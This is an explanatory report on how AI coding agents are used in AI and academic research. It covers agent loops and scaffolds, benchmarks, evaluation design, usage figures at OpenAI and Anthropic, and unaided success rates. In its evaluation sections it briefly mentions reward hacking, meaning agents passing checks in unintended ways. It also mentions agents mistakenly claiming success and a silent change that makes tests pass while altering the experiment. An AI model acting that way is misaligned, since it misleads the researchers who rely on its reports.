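# AI coding agents in research: how they are used and how their performance on multi-step tasks is measured

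## What is an AI coding agent, and what makes a task multi-step?

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results until it has finished a task. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can write a plausible fix for a bug but can't test it. In an agent, the software around the model runs the code and returns the output, so the model can check whether the fix works. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

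AI researchers now pass much of their programming work to coding agents, including writing training code, launching and monitoring experiments, and working out why experiments failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers at the company using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. How well the agents do this work is hard to establish because it depends on the model, the software around it, the test conditions and what counts as finished.

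### The loop

The loop begins with an instruction from a person. The scaffold, the software around the model (often called a harness), combines the instruction with a list of available tools, rules about permissions and details such as the current folder, and sends it all to the model as text. The model may respond with a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. The scaffold then runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The loop stops when the model responds with a message to the person instead. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer who works on Codex, reports that one instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls before that message arrives.

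The loop ends when the model stops producing tool calls, even if the task is incomplete. The model's last message may be a question or a mistaken claim that everything works.

Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the text grows at each step. Models read and write text in units called tokens, and each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process Bolin calls compaction. This lets the agent continue a long task, but it loses any details omitted from the shorter version unless it can find them again in the files.

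### What the scaffold adds

Scaffolds differ considerably. The minimal mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and does not manage the history, so an attempt ends when the context window is full. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for searching and editing files, lengthy standing instructions and automatic compaction of the history. Some scaffolds also let an agent start subagents, which are further copies of the loop that each do part of the work. Most scaffolds limit steps, time or tokens.

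Researchers disagree about whether any of this changes how many tasks an agent solves. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in those three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) built from real problem reports in open-source projects. They also reran the same combinations with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had mostly not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed.

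The exceptions are large, however. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The lower scores were associated with responses that hit the output limit, probably because OpenCode does not continue them. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

The scaffold can also matter more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks when the scaffold supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the scaffold instead shortened older tool results as the window filled and responded to repeated or stalled work.

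Scaffolds differ more in cost than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points within a model, mostly within the noise, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Liu and Han found much smaller gaps in money, from under 10% for some models to three or four times for another. The two studies used mostly different scaffolds, and they may also disagree partly because Vats and Golev added up all tokens, while Liu and Han priced them, and providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Vats and Golev also found that some agents in OpenHands-SDK failed by accepting a plausible but wrong solution, while agents in the other two scaffolds failed only by getting stuck or running out of time or steps.

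For these reasons, a score measures a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also defines what is being tested as this combination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised benchmark of software tasks, lists every result by model, scaffold and effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

### One task from start to finish

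In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher is fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The run stops after about three hours because the processors run out of memory. The researcher asks an agent to find the cause, fix it, rerun the job and report.

| What the agent does | What comes back | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the instruction | The location of the logs and code | Beforehand, by stating what must not change, such as the data |
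| Reads the log and the training script | The crash falls close to the first evaluation of the model | |
| Runs a short job with an early evaluation | No crash, so the guess was wrong | By pointing to a likelier cause |
| Measures the training documents and runs the longest one alone | A crash within a minute | |
| Edits the code to split long documents, then runs the tests | The tests pass | By choosing between splitting, shortening and dropping documents |
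| Launches the full job and checks the log at intervals | The job passes three hours, then fails because the disk is full | By approving the cost of the rerun |
| Deletes old saved copies of the model and restarts | The job finishes | By approving the deletion |
| Reports the cause, the changes and the result | The loop stops | By reviewing the changes before accepting them |

These steps are difficult mainly because they depend on one another; hardly any is difficult on its own. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running set of measurements. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone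 who knows what has already been tried.

People can intervene while an agent works by correcting it or giving it a new instruction. OpenAI found that, among tasks that would take a human four to eight hours and that its researchers' agents completed successfully, over half had involved at least one intervention. Not every intervention is meant to fix a mistake. In the invented case, deciding what to do with an overlong document is a research decision, and a careful researcher would want to make it even if the agent's choice were sound.

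### Why many steps make a task hard

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has a 98% chance of success regardless of what happened before. The chance of finishing the task is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a 100-step task, it falls to 13%. In this model, small gains in per-step reliability make a large difference. The 50-step task has a 61% chance of success at 99% per step and a 95% chance at 99.9%.

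Real agents do not fit this model well, because many errors can be fixed. The wrong guess about evaluation in the table wasted a few minutes but did no other harm. Suppose the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors. Then only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to about 90%, even though the agent is no more likely to get a step right the first time.

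Much therefore depends on whether an error is visible. A crash appears in the log. But if the agent had stopped the crash by training on fewer documents at a time, the job would have finished and every test would have passed, even though the experiment was no longer the one the researcher designed. Such an unnoticed error also violates the assumption of independence in the other direction, because everything built on it is wrong too.

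Some evidence on how agents repair their mistakes comes from Dan and colleagues, who compared runs of three models. Holding the scaffold, programming language and length of run constant, they found that runs in which the agent tested after its last edit had roughly double the odds of solving the task. This correlation doesn't show that testing causes success, because an agent with something worth testing is presumably already closer to a solution. They also found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, so continuing to work is not by itself a sign of recovery.

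Outcomes also vary with the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 60% of these sessions ended in at least partial success, compared with about 80% for users of intermediate skill or better. Under a stricter measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. A model made all these judgements by reading transcripts.

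### The parts of an evaluation

To turn the crashing job into a test, an evaluator would have to specify a task, an environment and a scorer. The task is the instruction together with a definition of success. The environment is the machine on which the agent works, including its files, data, memory and network access. The scorer determines whether the agent succeeded, and may be a set of automatic tests, a numerical measure, a human judge or another model. The evaluator also sets the number of attempts and the budget of time, tokens or money. The agent's result can be compared with a human baseline, which is the time or score that skilled people reach on the same task.

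Each of these choices can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that varied only the computing resources and kept the model and scaffold the same. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap on resources than under strict limits. Some of the gain came from fewer infrastructure failures, and the rest came from approaches that only work with ample resources. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a set of large software libraries, which exhausted the memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models used a method that needed less memory. Which kind of agent scores higher therefore depends on the limit. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, extra memory added only about 1.5 points.

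Time limits also need care. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 78 runs reached the limit, and 65 of them passed. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have lowered the model's score.

For scoring, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the scorer should check the database for the reservation. Even checking the outcome can go wrong if the agent passes in a way the task's author did not intend, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking.

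METR obtains most of its human baselines by paying professionals in software, machine learning or security to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and averaging the times of those who succeed. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster than these people, who are new to it, so what METR calls a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire two hours. These times are used to estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

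### One attempt or several

An agent's results can vary from run to run, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts it is based on. Anthropic describes three common measures: pass@1 is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.

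That calculation again assumes independence, this time between attempts. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the six would have succeeded on 98% of the tasks, but at least one succeeded on about two-thirds.

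Making several attempts at a task helps only if the user can tell which one is best. Reliable automatic tests can identify it with almost no effort. But a researcher who asks for an explanation of a strange result has no such test and would have to read and check every answer. For most research work, the success rate on the first attempt is therefore more relevant than the rate for the best of several.

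### Where the evidence comes from

Most published figures come from benchmarks. Their tasks and scoring are fixed, so agents can be compared directly if the scaffold and budget are known. However, benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Records of real use cover the untidy work that benchmarks leave out. Anthropic's study of expertise drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and OpenAI has analysed its own researchers' sessions. These records show what people ask for and how often they have to step in. But analysts usually have to infer success from the transcript, and Anthropic notes that it could not see whether anyone later used the code. The records also can't show how the same work would have gone without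 an agent.

Studies of people working with and without AI are designed to answer that last question. The strongest ones randomly assign people to one condition or the other, then compare their speed or the quality of their work. A variant compares people using two different models. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. This measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, but not how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

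## What work do researchers hand to coding agents?

Researchers mainly use coding agents to build, run and troubleshoot experiments, and still make most of the decisions about which experiments to do. The most complete records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding agents and also study how their own staff use them. There is less evidence from universities, and it comes mostly from surveys.

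### Six phases of research work

Measuring how much research agents do requires a list of research tasks. Economists who study automation usually take their task lists from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations. Its closest match to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computers. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes a more detailed list that divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks.

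The examples in the table are invented. They continue the fine-tuning project from the previous section, in which a training job ran out of memory on overlong documents.

| Phase | What it covers | A task a researcher might give an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Compare twelve finished runs and recommend two to continue |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Draft a specification for splitting long documents without losing text |
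| Build | Code and datasets | Write and test the splitting code, then produce the new dataset |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users | Launch the job, watch it overnight and restart it if it crashes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Plot the accuracy of the old and new models by document length |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Write a one-page memo on the results for the team |

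Epoch AI divides each phase further. The Run phase, for example, includes monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI generally split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to be more precise about tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

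The list is Epoch AI's first attempt, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming. It describes how people do research now, so it could leave out progress that future AI systems make in quite different ways.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, the AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

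Anthropic uses a similar idea of leading in an index of its own AI research and development work. The company reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

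### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to classify the tokens in its researchers' coding-agent sessions. In January, the researchers used the agents mostly for research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the Build phase. By August, every category had grown, and OpenAI highlights the growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

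This result should be read cautiously, because the number of tokens an agent writes is a poor measure of how much the work matters. An agent watching a long training run may produce text every time it checks the logs, while a recommendation to abandon a line of research might take one paragraph, even if it saves the team a month. Researchers could therefore consult agents about plans fairly often even if planning accounts for only a small share of tokens.

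Monitoring training runs is a natural task to hand to a coding agent. Someone has to watch each run, notice when something goes wrong and get the run working properly again, possibly at night. Many of the problems also leave clear signs in the logs. OpenAI's agents do this work comparatively well, with a 79% success rate in the company's November figures (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

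The pattern also fits how researchers described their work before they had such agents. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. They said that coming up with hypotheses was fast and implementing them was slow, though both were crucial. An agent that only writes and runs code can therefore do work that takes up many of a researcher's hours, while the researcher still chooses the hypotheses.

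Some evidence that researchers turn to agents for technical help comes from outside the agents' own records. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. OpenAI also says in *The work now within reach* that teams use agents to fix infrastructure problems that once needed a specialist.

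This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of a transcript, but it is indirect. Better infrastructure would also reduce requests for help, and the published chart covers only one channel. Still, staff at Anthropic described the same change a year earlier. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude, and a senior engineer said that junior colleagues came for help less often, though they got better answers.

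### How much they use agents

OpenAI has published two sets of usage figures, one in September and one in November 2026. Their definitions only partly match, so the two sets are not fully comparable. The November figures in this table are as reported by The Rundown AI.

| Measure | September report (mid-August) | November report (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily spending per researcher, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
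| Agent runtime, in workdays of eight hours | 3.1 for each workday of human labour | 5.7 per researcher per day, on average |
| Researchers who run four or more agents at once | A growing number | Over two-thirds, going by their average daily peak |

The spending figures are the easiest to compare because both are medians and both value the agents' tokens at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The company's own costs are presumably lower. Median spending roughly quadrupled in about two months, or doubled about every month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found the same rate for recent use by fitting trend lines whose slope can change partway through.

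Researchers can spend more on coding agents without delegating more work, for example by switching to a model with a higher price per token or by setting the same model to reason for longer.

Use also varies widely between researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By the time of the November report, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. A minority of researchers therefore account for much of the company's total use, and their days may look quite different from a typical researcher's.

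An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running, and an agent can run around the clock. The August figure of 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, roughly what a single agent would accumulate in one day. The October figure of 5.7 is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running without a break. Before June 2026, total agent workdays across the whole research organisation were still lower than total human labour.

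The two reports also use different denominators. The September figure is total agent runtime divided by total human labour, while the November figure is an average per researcher per day. The two measures are equal only if each researcher works exactly one standard workday on each day counted. The increase from 3.1 to 5.7 is most likely real growth, but the exact ratio between the two figures therefore means little.

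Runtime also doesn't measure the quality of the work. An agent that spends an afternoon on a wrong explanation adds as much runtime as one that spends it finding the bug. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran.

OpenAI tried to measure the value of agents more directly by surveying 101 people for the November report. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the result shows little more than how highly the respondents regard the agents.

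The September report includes subagents in its count of agents running at once, so a researcher who gives one instruction that leads an agent to start three subagents would be counted as running four. The November report probably counts the same way. If it does, some of the two-thirds of researchers running four or more agents are supervising a single project.

In the September report, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures miss some use because the company's tools change so quickly. The figures also come from a workforce with early access to new models and, as far as outsiders can tell, very generous budgets. A university laboratory that had to pay $2,400 per person per day would not use agents this way.

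### How people decide what to delegate

Usage records show what tokens are used for, but not why. The most detailed account of the reasons is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The study dates from August 2025, when Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its findings may not reflect current use.

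Debugging was the most common daily use (55% of respondents), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and implementing new features (37%). Respondents used Claude less often for high-level design and planning. In the transcripts, new features rose from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use between February and August, and code design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. These are shares of a sample, so they don't show whether the amount of any kind of work went up or down.

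Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year before. The earlier figure is rough because the survey asked people to recall it in bands of 20 percentage points. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, so most use involved a person working alongside the agent and checking its output. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, some as no checking at all and others as a light check.

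The effort needed to check Claude's work came up repeatedly in the interviews. One person praised Claude for any task "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". People also handed over work that was boring or self-contained, or where poor code was unlikely to matter much, such as throwaway research code. Some delegated in areas they knew little about if the problem looked simple, while others used Claude only where they could follow everything it did.

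One security engineer's experience supports the second group's view. Claude gave the engineer a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, the kind a talented junior engineer might propose, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem. A person who delegates work outside their own field would have trouble catching such an error.

Engineers did some tasks themselves because explaining them to Claude wasn't worth the time. One didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another said the biggest obstacle was that Claude lacked their knowledge of the team's code, and that doing the work themselves was often quicker than writing that knowledge down. These limits come from what an agent doesn't know about a project, so a more capable model would remove them only if it could find the missing information in the files.

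People consistently kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many expected this division of work to change.

Delegation also varied by team. Building new features accounted for 55% of Claude Code use on the pre-training team, which works on the first and largest stage of training a model, and much of this was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team did more front-end programming than most, often to visualise its data. Among non-technical employees, over half of the use was debugging, such as fixing network problems. *How agents are transforming work* similarly found that more than a quarter of what OpenAI's workers in business functions did with Codex, OpenAI's agent, was engineering or coding.

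Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included small tools, documentation and exploratory experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. The amount of work agents do is therefore a poor measure of how much human work they replace.

The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. About half the survey responses came from a post in an internal chat channel. The rest came from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied. The interviews were with the first 53 people who responded. The survey also asked employees for their names when they reported to their employer how useful its main product was.

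### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's 2026 study of expertise among its customers also looked at who makes the decisions in a Claude Code session. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution covers which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

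Anthropic found that, on average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. In the fine-tuning example, the user would decide whether to split or drop the long documents, and the agent would decide how to write the code that splits them. But Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions, and a planning decision, such as what counts as finished, can matter more than all the execution decisions that follow from it.

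A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per user instruction. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude also took more actions per instruction for users who seemed expert at the task than for novices, about 12 compared with five.

These numbers are lower than the 21 consecutive actions without human input reported in the 2025 workplace study, but the two were calculated differently. The workplace study averaged the longest run of actions in each transcript, while the later analysis averaged over all instructions. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't establish whether customers give Claude less freedom than Anthropic's staff do.

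People's use of Claude Code also changed over the seven months to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying programs, running pipelines and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together roughly doubled to 20%. Operating software is close to Epoch AI's Run phase, so its growth resembles the growth in monitoring at OpenAI. The fall in fixing and the growth in technical help at OpenAI do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic counted sessions by their main purpose while OpenAI counted tokens, and a category's share of sessions can fall even as the work in it grows.

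The sessions came from about 235,000 people, most of whom were not AI researchers. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no person takes part. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. In those sessions, the agent presumably makes nearly all the decisions after the first instruction, so people's share of decisions across all use of Claude Code is probably lower than these averages.

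OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They attributed the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. A few interviews can't establish how often agents contribute ideas, but they are a reason not to treat a small share of planning tokens as proof that agents contribute none.

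### Researchers at universities

Scientists outside the AI companies use coding agents too. Life, physical and social scientists together were the fifth-largest group in the Claude Code sessions where Anthropic could infer an occupation. Counting the scientists who don't use agents takes a survey, because session records only cover people who do.

For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had ever used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Part of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, because someone who had only tried a coding agent for research would count in the 81% but not in the 20%.

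The differences between fields were large:

| Field | Regular users of coding agents |
|---|---|
| Economics | 39% |
| Political science | 25% |
| Public health | 6% |
| Communication | 6% |
| Education | 4% |

Fields that used more AI overall also tended to use more coding agents, but agent use varied more between fields than overall AI use did. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used agents regularly, more than double the rate among tenured professors. The survey's explanation is that junior researchers are more comfortable with the technology, work more directly with code and data, and are under more pressure to publish. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents.

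Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. The gap was slightly larger among people who had already used AI for research, so it did not simply reflect who had tried AI. It also persisted between men and women in the same field and at the same career stage.

Social scientists mostly used AI for programming. Among those with coding agents, 97% used AI to write code for data analysis, compared with 77% of those who used only other AI tools. Editing prose was the next most common use, but only a third of all AI users had ever used AI to draft prose. In Epoch AI's terms, this is mostly Build and Analyse work, as it was at the AI companies, although an economist's analysis usually takes much less computing than a training run.

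Agent users in the survey reported posting about 75% more working papers and starting about 10% more empirical projects over the previous six months than others in the same field and at the same career stage. They did not report submitting more papers to journals. Agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing one, or the papers may not have had time to reach a journal. It is also quite possible that early users were already more productive. The same team is running a randomised experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code, which should help separate these explanations.

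The sample covers only quantitative social scientists, not physicists, biologists or people who work mainly with interviews and archives. It doesn't count researchers who use agents only through a desktop application, because the question was about command-line tools. The invitation offered access to a paid Claude account, which would have appealed most to people already curious about AI. The team expects respondents to be heavier users than non-respondents, although the respondents looked fairly similar to an earlier group who had received a more general invitation.

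If that is right, fewer than 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents in early 2026. The figure is also nine months old, and agent use at OpenAI grew several-fold in less time than that. Universities may not have followed the same path, since their researchers have smaller budgets and often work with data they may not be allowed to share with an outside company's model.

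## How often do agents finish the work researchers give them?

In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Both estimates depend on a model's judgement of how each session turned out. They cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show how much of all research agents could do. Anthropic's index covers its AI research and development as a whole, but it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how often Claude succeeds.

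### How OpenAI judges a session

A researcher's request for help with a broken training run doesn't come with a scorer, as a benchmark does, so OpenAI has to work out afterwards whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. For its September report, OpenAI used what it calls an "agentic classifier", presumably a model that can search for evidence as well as read the session. The steps below apply this method to the invented fine-tuning job that ran out of memory after three hours.

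1. OpenAI collects records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents.
2. The classifier estimates how long a person would need for the task, as a stand-in for its difficulty. If the estimate for the crashing job were five hours, the job would go into the four-to-eight-hour group.
3. The classifier looks for evidence of the outcome. A completed training run would be good evidence. The agent's own message that the bug is fixed would be much weaker.
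4. The classifier records any interventions, such as a researcher pointing to a likelier cause of the crash.
5. OpenAI sets aside the sessions whose outcome is uncertain and calculates the success rate from the rest.

In its September graph, OpenAI also omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This removes the noisiest results, but a success rate near 50% from 50 sessions would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

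OpenAI updated this method for its November report, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which does not mention how the new version treats uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI still excludes them, the 46% is a share of only the tasks with a known outcome, and the share of all tasks could be quite different. The March and October figures below both use the updated method, so they belong to one series, unlike the September report's figures.

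### Success by length and kind of task

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finish longer tasks less often, but the drop is smaller than a simple model would predict. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, the chance of finishing both would be 0.46², or 21%, but OpenAI estimated 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, against an estimate of 13%. Agents can fix some of their errors, which would help on long tasks. Researchers may also be choosier about which long tasks they hand over, and errors in the time estimates would put some short tasks in the longer group.

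The kind of work affects success at least as much as its length does. Between August 1 and October 18, the agents' unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. One likely reason is that monitoring requires an agent to notice a problem, while serving code has to give correct answers and run fast on many processors at once. Some of the gap could also come from length, if serving tasks tend to be longer.

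In Udinmwen's article, agents finished 25% of complex inference coding tasks without help. The other 75% includes any tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it, so the figures don't support the claim in the article's page summary that agents failed 75% of the tasks.

### How much help the agents needed

In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. The company concluded that agents still needed significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

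A hypothetical example shows how this fits with a much lower unaided rate. Suppose agents finish 35 of 100 tasks alone, finish another 40 with help, and fail 25. Their unaided success rate is 35%, their overall success rate is 75%, and just over half of their successes involved an intervention. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures about the same agents.

Neither the unaided rate nor the overall rate measures how much work researchers put into helping the agent. Answering a question in ten seconds counts as one intervention, as does spending an hour finding the agent's mistake. The unaided rate also penalises agents when researchers change their minds. If the researcher in the fine-tuning example decides halfway through to drop the long documents instead of splitting them, the new instruction counts as an intervention, even if the agent had done everything right.

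The distinction also matters for OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for direction and sets no success rate, so an unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of up to eight hours doesn't contradict the announcement. It also means readers can learn little from the announcement about how often such a system finishes a task that long.

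### When the mix of tasks changes

Agents' overall success rate can rise even if the agents stay the same, because researchers change which tasks they hand over as they learn what agents can do. For example, if agents succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their overall success rate would rise if researchers handed over a larger share of easy tasks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
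| Easy tasks (70% success) | 40 tasks, 28 successes | 60 tasks, 42 successes |
| Hard tasks (20% success) | 60 tasks, 12 successes | 40 tasks, 8 successes |
| All tasks | 100 tasks, 40 successes | 100 tasks, 50 successes |

The total rises from 40% to 50%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so its figures do not isolate changes in the agents' abilities. Grouping tasks by length partly addresses this, because a shift from long tasks to short ones would not affect the success rate within either group. But tasks of the same length can still vary widely in difficulty. Monitoring of training runs, where the agents succeed 79% of the time, grew between January and August. If monitoring made up a growing share of the two-to-four-hour tasks, it would have raised that group's success rate even if the agents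 had not improved.

However, a shift toward easier tasks is unlikely to explain the whole increase. With the success rates in the example, easy tasks would have to grow from 6% to 52% of the total to raise the overall rate from 23% to 46%. That would be a drastic change in seven months, and OpenAI also gave its researchers better models during that time.

The mix of tasks may also have moved the other way, toward harder ones. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Its customers seem to be doing the same. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex use in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If people hand over harder tasks as soon as agents can manage the easier ones, the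 success rate can stay flat while the agents improve quickly.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by publishing success rates for each kind of task and applying them to a fixed mix. Suppose the agents in the example had also improved, to 80% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. The overall success rate would have risen from 40% to 60%. With the original mix of 40 easy and 60 hard tasks, it would have risen only to 50%, so half of the increase would be due to the agents' improvement and half to the change in mix.

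### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's index, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, starts from the work instead of the agents' sessions. The index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, in which the AI leads a task at level 4 and needs little or no human involvement at level 5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, including 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people at the company do each kind of work and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

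Weighting by human working time can make a large difference. Suppose a company's work takes people 100 hours: 50 repairing data pipelines, 30 running evaluations, and 20 planning experiments. If Claude led only the pipeline repairs, it would lead 50% of the work but only a third of the categories.

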